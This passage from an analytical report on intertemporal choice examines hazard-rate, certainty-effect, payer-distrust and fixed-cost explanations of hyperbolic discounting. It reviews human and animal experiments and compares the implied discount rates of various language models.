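The chooser keeps to its original plan because the plan depended on the chance that a promise kept for ten years will last an eleventh, and the chooser faces that same chance when the ten years are up. Halevy proved that, however the hazard rate changes over time, a chooser who updates by Bayes's rule keeps to its plan if and only if its pure time preference is exponential. A Bayesian chooser with exponential time preference shows diminishing impatience exactly when it believes the hazard rate falls over time.

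Dasgupta and Maskin make the stronger claim that, under Sozou's assumptions, the chooser becomes even more determined to keep to the plan as the date approaches, because each year of survival lowers the expected hazard. The arithmetic doesn't support this. After five years, the chance of getting the $100 in year ten has risen from 50 to 75 per cent, and that of getting the $107 in year eleven from 47.6 to 71.4 per cent. The ratio between the two chances is the same as before, so the preference doesn't change. On either account, uncertainty about the hazard does not make the chooser give up waiting.

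Asking again could therefore help distinguish a doubtful chooser from a present-biased one, provided the question concerns the same promise. If a new payer makes the offer in year ten, the chooser has no evidence about that payer and should start again from a hazard rate of 10 per cent. It will take the $100, and an experimenter who overlooks the change of payer will record a reversal. The problem is worse with a language model that answers each question in a separate conversation, because it has no memory of the promise having survived. The experimenter would have to include that history in the question.

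### When the reward might come early

Dasgupta and Maskin wanted to explain actual changes of mind, such as starting to save for Christmas in January and spending the money in August. In their model, the chooser is unsure when the reward will come, as well as whether it will. They assume that evolution shaped the urges of animals and people to suit the choices they typically faced, and that the timing of rewards in those choices was uncertain.

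In the simplest version of their model, the blackbird can wait by a raspberry bush for a reward V, most likely at time T, or by a blackberry bush for a larger reward V′, most likely at a later time T′. It can watch only one bush at a time. Crows may take the fruit at a known, constant hazard rate r. Either fruit may also ripen early. At each moment before the likely date, the probability of ripening is the same amount q per unit of time for both bushes, and whatever probability remains falls on the likely date itself. At the outset, the raspberries are worth

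V × [ ∫ q e^(−rt) dt + (1 − qT) e^(−rT) ], with the integral running from 0 to T

The integral covers the chance that the fruit ripens early, and the other term covers the chance that it ripens on the likely date. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that if the bird is indifferent between the bushes at some moment before T, it prefers the blackberries before that moment and the raspberries from then until T.

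Suppose the raspberries hold 100 calories and will most likely ripen on day 10, the blackberries hold 106 and will most likely ripen on day 12, and r and q are both 0.05 per day. On the first day the raspberries are worth 69.7 calories and the blackberries 71.1, so the bird waits by the blackberries. By day 9, if neither fruit has ripened, the raspberries are worth 95.3 and the blackberries 93.2, so the bird moves to the raspberries.

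As time passes without ripe fruit, the likely date gets closer, which raises the value of each bush's fruit in proportion to its current value. If the bird is indifferent between the bushes, this gain is the same for both. But the wait also reduces the chance that the fruit will ripen early, and that loss is greater for the blackberries because the bird has more to gain from getting them early. The result doesn't require q to be constant or the same for both bushes, and it allows for fruit that ripens late, but some restriction is necessary. If only the raspberries could ripen early during some period, going through that period without ripe fruit would lower their relative value instead.

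The bird's change of mind is sensible because it gains by moving, and it would have no reason to stop itself. The urge to switch is suited to uncertain dates and causes trouble only when the dates are fixed. In experiments that began in the 1970s, pigeons chose between a small amount of food soon and a larger amount later, with fixed delays and a chance to switch. They could peck another key to remove that chance. Few pigeons pecked it often in the early rounds, and most of those that came to use it regularly had often switched to the smaller amount before. Dasgupta and Maskin interpret this as birds learning to restrain an urge that served them badly in the laboratory.

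Mazeika and colleagues cite Dasgupta and Maskin's paper for human hyperbolic discounting when they argue that larger models care about the future. The paper does not support that argument. Dasgupta and Maskin take the evidence on human discounting from other researchers and contribute an explanation based on uncertainty. The blackbird in their example discounts because crows may come, and it changes its mind because early ripening becomes less likely. Neither behavior implies a special concern for the distant future. Dasgupta and Maskin also set out to explain changes of mind over time, but Mazeika and colleagues never had a model reconsider a choice after a wait.

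### Objections to the hazard explanation

The main objection is that the known risks are too small. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than those researchers observe in people and animals. They estimate that the risk of death at age 65 is roughly 1 to 1.6 per cent a year. The human answers to the Kirby questionnaire imply a discount rate of 175 per cent at a delay of one year. For doubt alone to produce that rate, a person would have to believe that only 17 per cent of payments promised a year ahead would arrive.

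The risk of death also rises with age after childhood, which by itself would make people more impatient about delays further off, not less. Halevy shows that learning can offset this, because a person who is still alive has reason to think they are robust. If a person's belief about their own frailty follows an exponential distribution, the expected risk falls only if it starts out higher than the rate at which ageing increases it. In Tannira and Bettencourt's example of retirement, ageing raises the main part of the death risk by about 9 per cent for every year of age. Even at 65 the yearly risk of death is far below 9 per cent, so for most adults the effect of ageing would outweigh that of learning. Doubts about a payer don't raise this problem, because a payer need not become less reliable over the years.

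Tannira and Bettencourt reply that mortality is only one part of the discount rate. Interruptions and spoilage are also hazards, and their rates add to the mortality rate. Other influences slow the growth of the reward, which produces the same choices as faster discounting. If a reward grows at an average rate g but fluctuates with volatility σ, a chooser with risk aversion η should treat it as growing at only g − ησ²/2. With a volatility of 30 per cent a year and a risk aversion of 3, the penalty is 13.5 percentage points a year, about ten times the risk of death at 65. People are even more averse to risk when they have little more than the minimum needed to live on. In Tannira and Bettencourt's formula, someone with resources 20 per cent above that minimum is six times as risk-averse as a rich person.

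These replies may well account for steep discounting in farming, investment or foraging. They help less with the standard experiment, because the dollar amount of a promised $105 in a month doesn't grow or fluctuate. Even if they are right, much of the objection holds, since the additional discounting comes largely from influences other than hazards. Tannira and Bettencourt acknowledge that they did not derive beta-delta present bias.

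The objection has less force for language models. For distrust alone to explain the rates of 3.8 to 11.4 per cent that Fish and colleagues measured, a model would have to believe that between 4 and 11 promises in a hundred fail within a year. A cautious adviser might think that of an unnamed payer, though this doesn't show that the models do. Explaining the 46 per cent from the Kirby questionnaire in the same way would require an expectation of 37 failures in a hundred, which is harder to believe of an ordinary payer.

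In *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007) had 31 University of Tokyo students choose between immediate sums and a hypothetical 1,000 yen delayed by between a week and 25 years. The students then estimated, as a percentage, how sure they were of getting the delayed money. Their estimates fell with delay, and a hyperbola fitted the fall better than an exponential, as Sozou's theory requires. Students whose estimates fell faster tended to discount more steeply (rank correlation 0.47).

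The risks the students stated, however, were larger than their choices required, which is the opposite of the problem with mortality. They typically put the chance of receiving money after a one-year delay at about 60 per cent, yet the median discount rate the researchers report values money due in a year at about 85 per cent of its face value. If the students had multiplied each sum by their stated chance of getting it, they would have discounted much more than they did. Either they did not use those probabilities when choosing, or they made them up when asked. Takahashi and colleagues also found no significant correlation between delay discounting and their measure of how strongly each student marked down money for the stated risk. They concluded that doubt doesn't explain all of the discounting, though a sample this small could easily miss a moderate correlation.

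People generally dislike uncertain payment dates, according to the experiments reviewed in *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (Chan and Toyoizumi, 2025). The hyperbola with k = 0.1 predicts the opposite if a chooser averages over the possible dates. A payment with equal chances of coming at once or in 20 years is then worth 67 per cent of its face value, while one due in exactly ten years is worth 50 per cent. The prediction is the same whether the chooser doubts that delayed payments will arrive or trusts every promise but is impatient. The dislike of uncertain dates therefore counts against the averaging rule, and gives no reason to prefer impatience to doubt as an explanation.

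### What a good hyperbolic fit shows

A good fit shows that the implied rate falls as the delay gets longer, over the delays tested and in roughly the proportion the formula requires. It does not establish that the chooser is unsure of the hazard rate. Takahashi and colleagues note that a chooser with one fixed hazard rate would produce a curve of the same family if perceived time grew as the logarithm of real time, making long delays feel shorter than they are. Chan and Toyoizumi get a nearly hyperbolic curve from a known, constant hazard by giving extra weight to bad surprises, which is one of several ways people may depart from plain averaging over risks.

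The usual experiment also can't separate the effect of an interval's length from the effect of how far in the future it ends, because every choice is between money now and money later. Halevy reports that the psychologist Daniel Read has argued that people discount more in total when an interval is divided into parts. If so, short intervals would have high discount rates whenever they begin, and a curve built from delays that all start now would look hyperbolic even if moving both dates into the future by the same amount didn't affect people's choices. Separating the two effects requires choices between two future dates, which Mazeika and colleagues did not include in their test.

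The fitted k could therefore reflect impatience, an expected hazard rate or a mixture of the two. GPT-4o's close hyperbolic fit is equally compatible with a strong preference for money now and with valuing $1,000 in five years at the full $1,000 if payment were certain.

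## The extra weight given to certainty

Someone who multiplies each sum by its chance of arriving will discount later money steeply only if they strongly doubt it will come. Many people weigh chances differently. They might prefer $3 for sure to an 80 per cent chance of $4, yet prefer a 40 per cent chance of $4 to a 50 per cent chance of $3, although the second pair only halves the chances in the first. Expected utility, the standard theory of risky choice, multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, so halving both chances should not change which option a person prefers. Economists call the extra weight on the sure outcome the certainty effect, and the French economist Maurice Allais described it in 1953. It matters for intertemporal choice because money paid on the spot is certain, while a promise of later money always carries some doubt.

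### Three reactions to a small doubt

Believing that a payment may fail, disliking risk and overweighting certainty affect the choice rule in different ways. The belief lowers p(T), the chance of payment. In expected utility, disliking risk means that each extra dollar adds less to v(X) than the one before. Overweighting certainty replaces p in the choice rule with a decision weight g(p) that drops sharply as soon as p falls below one, while the belief and the value of money stay the same.

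The table shows the smallest later payment that each of four hypothetical choosers would accept in place of $100 now. The first three don't mind the wait itself. The second values money by its square root, and the third treats any probability below 1 as nine-tenths of its actual value. The fourth prefers the present for its own sake, with a beta of 0.9. In the last column, a lottery halves the chance of receiving whichever payment they choose.

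| Chooser | Later payment certain | Later payment 99% likely | 99% likely, then both chances halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt only | $100.00 | $101.01 | $101.01 |
| Doubt and dislike of risk | $100.00 | $102.03 | $102.03 |
| Doubt and overweighting of certainty | $100.00 | $112.23 | $101.01 |
| Doubt and taste for the present | $111.11 | $112.23 | $112.23 |

With a doubt of one in a hundred, the first chooser requires about a dollar extra and the third more than twelve. If the delay is one month, their implied annual rates are 12 and 138 per cent. Reducing the doubt to one in a thousand only lowers the third chooser's required payment to $111.22, because most of the extra amount compensates for having any doubt at all. The third and fourth choosers give the same answer in the middle column, which represents the conditions of most discounting experiments, but different answers in the other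 two.

### Halevy's model

In 2008 Halevy built the certainty effect into a discount function:

D(t) = δ^t × g((1 − r)^t)

Here r is the chance that the promise fails in any one period, so (1 − r)^t is the chance that it survives t periods. Delta is a constant pure time preference (Halevy wrote it as beta, but this report uses beta for present bias). The function g turns chances into decision weights, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. If g(p) = p, the formula reduces to the constant hazard rate of the previous section. Halevy makes g convex (it curves upwards), so every chance between zero and one gets a decision weight smaller than the chance itself.

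Halevy's example offers $100 now or $110 in four weeks, and then the same pair 26 weeks later. The chance of failure is 1 per cent a week and the chooser has no pure time preference. Putting numbers on it requires a particular g. Abdellaoui, Kemel and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences in an Integrated Framework*, estimated one from the choices of 100 students in Berlin between lotteries paying up to €500:

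g(p) = exp(−1.405 × (−ln p)^0.675)

This curve gives a 99 per cent chance a weight of only 94 per cent. It also gives extra weight to very small chances, so it isn't convex everywhere, but near certainty it behaves as Halevy's account requires. The last column below shows the result of applying the curve to the four payments, with value still proportional to money.

| Payment | Chance of arriving | Expected dollars | Weighted value |
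|---|---|---|---|
| $100 now | 100% | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| $110 in 4 weeks | 96.1% | $105.67 | $93.69 |
| $100 in 26 weeks | 77.0% | $77.00 | $56.67 |
| $110 in 30 weeks | 74.0% | $81.37 | $58.85 |

Someone who maximizes expected dollars waits for the $110 in both cases, but someone who uses the weighted values takes the $100 when it is available now and waits for the $110 when both payments are far off. This is diminishing impatience, and it does not come from learning about the payer, because the hazard rate is constant and known.

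This chooser also changes its mind. If the promise still stands after 26 weeks, the $100 is available at once and the $110 is again four weeks away. If the chooser ignores the risk already survived and weighs the chances afresh, it takes the $100. The Bayesian doubter in the previous section kept to its plan because surviving the wait didn't change the ratio between the chances of receiving the two payments. The ratio doesn't change here either, but the $100 is now certain, and this chooser gives certainty extra weight.

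The condition for diminishing impatience follows from the formula. Impatience at time t is the ratio D(t) / D(t + 1), and delta contributes the same amount to it at every date. The ratio is highest at the start if g((1 − r)^(t+1)) is greater than g(1 − r) × g((1 − r)^t) at every later date. For this to hold whatever the hazard rate, the general requirement is

g(pq) > g(p) × g(q)

for chances p and q strictly between zero and one. Convexity alone does not guarantee it. The function g(p) = p² is convex, but it makes the two sides equal, so the chooser acts as if the hazard were roughly twice as high and still discounts exponentially.

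Halevy's condition was that the elasticity of g must rise with p, meaning that a 1 per cent change in p must produce a larger percentage change in g as p grows. This is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if g(p) is 0.9p for every p below one and g(1) is one, the inequality holds even though the elasticity is constant below certainty. Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito (2020), in *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time*, called the earlier characterisations incomplete and proved that the inequality is the exact condition for the certainty effect. They also proved that, if people treat a delayed reward as a lottery with a constant hazard rate, the certainty effect and present-biased reversals imply each other.

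The function that jumps at certainty gives D(t) = 0.9 × (δ(1 − r))^t for any delay above zero. This has the same form as the beta-delta curve, but the factor of 0.9 comes from the weight lost when an outcome is no longer certain. Choices between dated sums therefore can't show whether a beta of 0.9 measures present bias or the extra weight given to certainty.

### Putting the same risk on both payments

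The psychologists Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma published an experiment in 1995 that can separate them. They asked six groups of people to make hypothetical choices between 100 and 110 Dutch guilders, with the larger sum paid four weeks after the smaller. For three groups the smaller sum was immediate, and for the other three it was 26 weeks away. In each set of three, one group chose between payments that were certain, one between payments with a 90 per cent chance, and one between payments with a 50 per cent chance.

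| Option chosen | Both certain | Both 90% likely | Both 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 guilders now | 82% | 54% | 39% |
| 110 guilders in 4 weeks | 18% | 46% | 61% |
| 100 guilders in 26 weeks | 37% | 25% | 33% |
| 110 guilders in 30 weeks | 63% | 75% | 67% |
| Extra share choosing the smaller sum when it is immediate | 45 points | 29 points | 6 points |

A pure taste for the present can't explain the first row. Someone who prefers 100 guilders now to 110 in four weeks should also prefer a 50 per cent chance of the first to a 50 per cent chance of the second, because the 50 per cent multiplies both sides of the choice rule and cancels, however steep d(T) is. It also cancels for someone who doubts the later payment, whether or not they also dislike risk.

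A probability applied to both payments doesn't cancel in Halevy's model. When the payments are certain, people choose between a sure 100 guilders and a slightly doubtful 110. The 50 per cent lottery makes both doubtful and leaves little difference between them. With the Berlin curve and a failure rate of 1 per cent a week, the 110 guilders are worth as much as 93.7 guilders now when the payments are nominally certain. The figure rises to 102.1 when both have a 90 per cent chance and 105.4 when both have a 50 per cent chance. The observed choices shift in the same order.

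Careless answers to a more complicated question would have pulled the shares towards 50 per cent, but the share choosing the immediate sum fell past 50 to 39 per cent, and the shares in the distant pair stayed well away from 50. More seriously, people may have taken the stated 50 per cent chance to cover every risk, including default, so that it replaced their own doubts about the payer. That would make even someone who simply maximises expected value more patient. But a stated 90 per cent chance should then have had the same effect, and its effect was smaller.

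Bethany Weber and Gretchen Chapman replicated the finding in 2005, again with hypothetical money. Chakraborty and colleagues note that the reverse also holds, in that delaying sure outcomes almost removes the certainty effect.

### Real money and payments people trusted

Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, tested the role of certainty with real payments to 80 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego. They used a convex time budget, which lets people split money between two dates instead of choosing one. Students divided 100 tokens between a payment one week away and another 28 or 56 days after that. Each token was worth 20 cents at the later date and 14 to 20 cents at the sooner one, so waiting earned between 0 and 43 per cent. Each student made 84 decisions, and a random draw determined which one counted.

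The researchers tried to make both payments equally easy to collect and equally safe. They admitted only students who lived on campus and had locked mailboxes there, where campus mail guaranteed delivery. Each student received $5 on each date whatever they chose, so even those who put every token on one date had two cheques to collect and cash. The students addressed both envelopes themselves and wrote the amounts inside. The cheques came from Andreoni personally, with a business card and a promise to deliver by hand any that failed to arrive. All 80 students said they believed they would be paid.

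Because other risks were small, the researchers could set the chance of each payment. Right after the decisions, they rolled a ten-sided die separately for the sooner and later payments. Under expected utility theory, only the ratio of the two chances should affect how people divide the tokens, so the researchers compared pairs of conditions with the same ratio.

| Chances of sooner and later payment | Same ratio, lower chances | Difference in the share of the budget put on the sooner payment |
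|---|---|---|
| 100% and 100% | 50% and 50% | 27 points on average, in either direction |
| 100% and 80% | 50% and 40% | 15 points higher when the sooner payment was certain |
| 80% and 100% | 40% and 50% | 16 points lower when the later payment was certain |

In the first comparison, 85 per cent of the students broke the prediction at least once, and those who did broke it in about 11 of 14 opportunities. In the other two comparisons, students favoured whichever payment was certain, even when it was the later one. When neither payment was certain, expected utility described choices well. Estimates from the 50-50 condition closely predicted average choices in the other two risky conditions.

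No payment in this experiment was immediate, so the results show that certainty attracts people even when immediacy plays no part. For the same reason, the experiment did not measure present bias or show that risk removes it. The link to ordinary discounting experiments is an inference. If people favour certainty this much, and only immediate payments are certain, they will look present-biased.

The first comparison also created a problem for Halevy's model. Students put more on the sooner date under certainty than under the 50-50 lotteries when waiting earned nothing, but less when it earned a lot. If g weights each payment separately, it should shift choices in the same direction at every interest rate. Andreoni and Sprenger therefore rejected probability weighting and suggested that people value certain money with one function and risky money with another. One awkward consequence is that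 such a person may prefer a sure sum to a gamble that pays at least as much in every case.

### The dispute over the 2012 experiment

Students have a simpler reason to divide the tokens more evenly under risk. A student who puts everything on one date has a 50 per cent chance of getting nothing beyond the fixed $5 payments, whereas one who uses both dates has a 25 per cent chance, because the die decides each payment separately. Under certainty, students don't face this risk and can put everything on whichever date earns more. They put all the tokens on one date in 81 per cent of the choices under certainty, compared with 26 per cent in the 50-50 condition.

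Cheung (2013), in *On the Elicitation of Time Preference under Conditions of Risk*, tested this explanation in two experiments with Australian students. In the first, 81 students used a price list that made them choose one payment or the other, so they could not spread the risk. Their choices were almost the same whether payments were certain or 50 per cent likely, and the estimated annual discount rates were 39.1 and 38.8 per cent.

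In the second, 63 students divided tokens as before, but in one condition a single lottery decided both payments, so splitting the tokens gave no protection. Choices differed from those made under certainty by an average of about 30 tokens with separate lotteries and about 15 with a single lottery. Cheung concluded that spreading risk accounts for at least part of the effect. The remaining half has no settled explanation, though some students may have misunderstood the single lottery and kept splitting their tokens.

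Spreading risk, which seemed to rule out probability weighting, is compatible with it if people weigh the two payments as a package. If one payment is worth more than the other and each has a separate 50-50 lottery, there is a 75 per cent chance of receiving at least the smaller payment's value, a 50 per cent chance of receiving at least the larger's, and a 25 per cent chance of receiving both. Rank-dependent utility applies the weighting function g to these cumulative chances. With g(p) = p², extra value gets a weight of 0.5625 − 0.25 + 0.0625, or 0.375, when added to the smaller payment, but only 0.25 when added to the larger. The chooser therefore evens out the payments.

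The null result with the price list does not refute Keren and Roelofsma's finding. Cheung's earliest payment was a week away, and the envelopes went by guaranteed express post. If students trusted both payments completely, Halevy's model also predicts no change, because g(0.5) multiplies both sums equally. Cheung also did not repeat the comparisons in which only one payment was certain. Those comparisons remain the 2012 experiment's best evidence for the certainty effect, although its risky conditions again gave students a reason to spread their tokens.

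Other critics reinterpreted the data. Miao and Zhong (2015), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, a comment with the same title as the original paper, ran a richer version of the experiment. Their results supported separating people's attitude to risk from their wish to even out payments over time, rather than a preference for certainty. Schmidt, in *Risk Preferences may be Time Preferences*, argued that the 2012 results fit discounted expected utility, because the original analysis treated receiving income as the same as consuming it.

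In *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences* (2015), a reply to three published comments on their 2012 paper of the same title, Andreoni and Sprenger maintained that payment risk can be mistaken for present bias and that measures of risk preference can't stand in for the desire to smooth payments over time. They thought the comments underscored both conclusions. The first is plausible on other grounds, but the 2012 experiment supports it only indirectly, and the critics had offered other explanations for the behaviour it rested on.

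### Does present bias survive risk?

Abdellaoui and colleagues offered a more direct challenge. Students in Berlin chose between a riskier lottery paid earlier and a safer one paid up to a year later. The draw always took place immediately. One student in ten received a payment based on a real choice. Present bias persisted even though the payments were risky, with an estimated beta of 0.972.

That is evidence that the bias doesn't disappear completely under risk, but a beta of 0.972 reduces the value of delayed money by less than 3 per cent. The experiment also had no matching choices between guaranteed payments at different times, so it can't show how much larger the bias would have been without the risk. Certainty could still cause most of the usual bias, even though a small part remains under risk.

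An experiment with work instead of money found a much larger change. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, had online workers divide 360 short counting tasks between a Wednesday and the Wednesday after. They chose two days before the first Wednesday and again on that day, when the first share of the work was due. Present-biased workers shift work to the following week when they make the second choice. The estimated beta was 0.895 under the usual procedure, in which each choice had a 10 per cent chance of counting, and 0.281 when workers knew that the choice they were making would count.

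This repeats the logic of Keren and Roelofsma with consequences people felt the same day. It also suggests that many experiments understate present bias, because they pay for one choice picked at random, which makes even "certain" rewards uncertain. The intermediate results fit the certainty effect less well. When a choice had a 20 per cent chance of counting, beta was 0.775, but at 50 per cent it was already 0.336, statistically indistinguishable from the figure under certainty. If certainty itself were responsible, most of the drop should have come between 50 per cent and certainty. Workers may instead have taken the choice more seriously once they knew which exchange rate between the two days would apply.

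If Halevy's account is right, then among people with similar doubts about being paid, those who overweight certainty most should also be the most present-biased. *Is it All Connected?*, which compared many such tendencies in the same people, found no evidence that probability weighting is related to present bias. Differences in how much people trust the payer could hide a link, but the result counts against treating the two as one trait.

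### What is missing for language models

No published study appears to have run the Keren and Roelofsma design on a language model. The discounting studies described earlier varied sums and delays but didn't put a common risk on both payments, so they can't separate a preference for immediate payment from an overweighting of certainty.

If a model gives extra weight to certainty, less doubt is needed to explain its choices. Gemini 3 Pro Preview usually chose $100 now over $105 in a month. A chooser interested only in expected dollars would make that choice only if it put the chance of not being paid later at nearly 5 per cent or more. With the Berlin weighting curve, 0.7 per cent would be enough. Gemini's especially high rate at one month would also make sense if the first trace of doubt lowered the later payment's value more than further doubt did, though a preference for the present would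 have the same effect. Nobody has shown that the model weighs chances as the Berlin students did, and a test would have to measure that separately from its patience.

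## Distrust of the payer and the fixed costs of waiting

One-off distrust is the belief that any delayed payment fails with some fixed probability f, however long the delay. For example, a payer who never meant to pay will fail to deliver whether the money is due in a week or in ten years. In the choice rule d(T) × p(T) × v(X) − c > v(S), one-off distrust sets p(T) to 1 − f at every delay above zero. Under a hazard rate, by contrast, the probability of failure rises with each extra month of delay.

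The c in the rule is the transaction cost of a delayed payment. The recipient has to note the date, pay in the cheque and chase it if it doesn't come. That is about as much trouble for a cheque due in a month as for one due in five years, so the simplest assumption is that c doesn't depend on the delay. A person who trusts the payer and doesn't mind waiting may still choose $100 now over $101 next month because the extra dollar isn't worth the trouble.

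Suppose the chooser also discounts at an ordinary rate r and values money in proportion to its amount. The later sum X that makes up for giving up S now is then

one-off distrust: X = S × e^(rT) / (1 − f)

transaction cost: X = (S + c) × e^(rT)

constant hazard: X = S × e^((r + λ)T)

The table gives these sums for $100 now, with r at zero, and the implied annual rate in brackets.

| Reason for discounting | One month | One year | Five years |
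|---|---|---|---|
| One-off distrust, 5% | $105.26 (61.6%) | $105.26 (5.1%) | $105.26 (1.0%) |
| Transaction cost, $5 | $105.00 (58.5%) | $105.00 (4.9%) | $105.00 (1.0%) |
| Hazard rate, 5% a year | $100.42 (5.0%) | $105.13 (5.0%) | $128.40 (5.0%) |

One-off distrust and a transaction cost both add a fixed amount to what the chooser demands for waiting, however long the delay. Spread over a month, that amount implies a very high annual discount rate, but over five years it barely affects the rate. A front-end delay removes the effect, because the chooser then doubts both payments equally and has to collect either one later. The hazard of nonpayment still applies to the extra time between the two payments. In choices between dated sums, one-off distrust therefore looks exactly like the beta of present bias.

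One-off distrust is also an extreme case of the unknown hazard rate. If one payer in a hundred defaults at once and the other 99 never do, the average chance of payment is 99 per cent at every delay. Luhmann and Bixter (2014), in *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize "Irrational" Temporal Preferences*, asked 42 students about everyday risks, such as whether an open place on a college course would stay open. The longer something had already lasted, the more likely the students thought it was to last through a further fixed interval, but their average estimate rose only from 48 to 53 per cent. This fits a slowly falling hazard better than a risk that exists only at the start. Promised money may be different, because a dishonest payer's promise can look sound until the day it falls due.

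### Waiting for someone unreliable

Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013), in *Rational snacking*, gave the marshmallow test to a small sample of 28 young children. Before the test, during an art project, the adult in charge twice promised to fetch better supplies. She kept her promises to some children and broke them to others. Then she offered each child one marshmallow now or two after a wait. Children to whom she had kept her promises held out for about 12 minutes, and the others for about three, according to Boing Boing's *Marshmallow Study and class* (2012).

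In the University of Rochester's *Delaying Gratification Depends as Much on Nurture as on Nature*, Kidd says waiting makes sense only if the child expects the second marshmallow "after a reasonably short delay". The broken promises may have led children to doubt that the adult would bring it, to expect her to take a long time, or both.

Michaelson, de la Vega and colleagues (2013) raised another difficulty in *Delaying gratification depends on social trust*. Children who don't get the supplies they were expecting may wait less because they are in a worse mood or have less willpower, even if they haven't lost trust. The researchers therefore varied trust without giving or withholding any reward. They had 78 American adults read about a trustworthy, an untrustworthy and a neutral character, then imagine each one offering choices such as $40 now or $65 in 70 days. People chose to wait least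 often when the untrustworthy character made the offer.

These participants met all three characters and rated their trustworthiness before choosing, so they could have guessed the experiment's purpose. In a second experiment, each of 138 adults met only one character, with a matching computer-generated face, and gave the ratings after choosing. They chose between $5 now and $11 to $34 after 4 to 150 days. The fitted k was again higher for the untrustworthy character, with no detectable difference in k between the trustworthy and neutral characters.

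Participants were randomly assigned to characters, so the groups should have been about equally patient. The difference in k must therefore come from the character, which is direct evidence that a fitted discount rate can include doubt about the payer. However, the money was hypothetical, and an untrustworthy character is also unlikeable, so some people may have wanted to be done with the person quickly. The offers were also poorly suited to detecting small doubts. A chooser with no impatience would take $5 now over $11 later only if the chance of receiving the $11 were below about 45 per cent, which may be why trust beyond the neutral level made no difference.

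The experiment also does not show which kind of doubt people had. One-off distrust would raise the required payment by the same proportion at four days as at 150, whereas a higher hazard rate would raise it by more at the longer delay. Michaelson and colleagues summarised each person's answers in a single k, which combines the two effects.

In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, Pesch and Koenig (2018) adapted the art project for 75 children aged three and four. An adult either brought the promised supplies, came back and said there were none, or said she was keeping the best ones for herself and brought a different set.

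| What the adult did | Average wait | Waited the full 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Kept her promise | 12.2 minutes | 72% |
| Meant well but brought nothing | 8.9 minutes | 40% |
| Kept the best for herself but brought others | 6.6 minutes | 28% |

The difference is in the same direction as the one Kidd and colleagues found, but much smaller than their fourfold gap. The children in the last row got new supplies and still waited less than the first group, which makes mood a less likely explanation. The children's ratings of their own mood also did not differ between the groups. In a later online study, *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?*, children aged five and six waited longer when a partner promised to wait too than when the partner sounded unsure.

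In all of these experiments, participants had information about the character or record of the person making the offer. A language model asked to choose between $100 now and $105 in a month is usually given no information about the payer. The human results show that such information can change choices, but we can't infer from them how much trust a model's choices reflect when the question leaves it out.

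### A cost of four dollars

Benhabib, Bisin and Schotter (2009), in *Present-bias, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and fixed costs*, looked for a fixed cost in the choices of 27 students at New York University. In one session, the students stated what sum today would be worth as much to them as $10, $20, $30, $50 or $100 after a delay of three days to six months. In another, they stated what later sum would be worth as much to them as a given sum today. A random draw selected one answer to determine a real payment, under rules that made it best for anyone indifferent to risk to answer honestly.

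For a delayed payment of y dollars, and with exponential discounting, their discount function is

D(y, T) = α × e^(−rT) − b / y, for any delay above zero

An α below one takes away a fixed fraction of every delayed payment, while b takes away a fixed number of dollars. The researchers could estimate both because they varied the amounts. A fixed cost of $4 reduces a delayed $10 to $6 but a delayed $100 only to $96. If the delay is one month and there is no other discounting, the implied annual rates are 613 and 49 per cent. A fixed cost can also explain the magnitude effect, the common finding that people seem more patient about larger sums.

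The fixed cost, b, averaged $3.88 when the researchers set α to one. When they estimated α as well, b hardly changed and α was close to one, with no student below 0.92. In the session where students named the sum today, b was only about $2.

Benhabib and colleagues presented this as evidence against the beta-delta form of present bias. It also counts against one-off distrust, which would reduce the value of every delayed payment by the same fraction and push α below one. They warned that their estimate of α could be too high if students don't spend the money as soon as they get it. This matters for present bias, since money saved for later brings no immediate pleasure, but much less for distrust, because a cheque already in hand is safe whenever its owner spends it.

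In the session that produced the $3.88 average, seven students gave the highest answer allowed to every question, so the experimenters' ceiling partly determined their estimates. This is probably why six students have exactly the same estimated cost, $5.38. Without those six, the average is still $3.43, so they aren't the source of the finding.

The reason for the $4 is less clear. The experimenters sent later payments to the students' campus mailboxes to spare them any trouble, and both immediate and later payments came as cheques, so banking them took the same effort. Benhabib and colleagues suggest that the cause is a psychological dislike of the transaction.

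Meyer (2016), in *Explaining the Fixed Cost Component of Discounting*, found a simpler explanation for the fixed cost in the choices of 76 students between sums of $10 to $500. The estimated cost was about $5 for students without a job and well under $1 for those with one, and it fell as income rose. People who are short of cash may need some money today, which raises the value of the immediate sum, v(S), without making the later one any harder to collect. Meyer also cites a study of 413 Danish adults that found no fixed cost. The trouble of collecting the later sum is therefore only one of several possible causes of an estimated fixed cost b.

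### Rates at four delays

If a language model also applies a fixed penalty to any delay, its choices should imply a high discount rate at short delays that drops quickly as the delay grows. The best available data come from Fish and colleagues, who calculated an implied annual rate for each of their four delays as well as the pooled rates given earlier.

| Model | One month | Six months | One year | Five years |
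|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.4% | 4.8% | 7.3% | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.1% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 8.4% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 8.5% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 8.4% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
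| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 6.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 6.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
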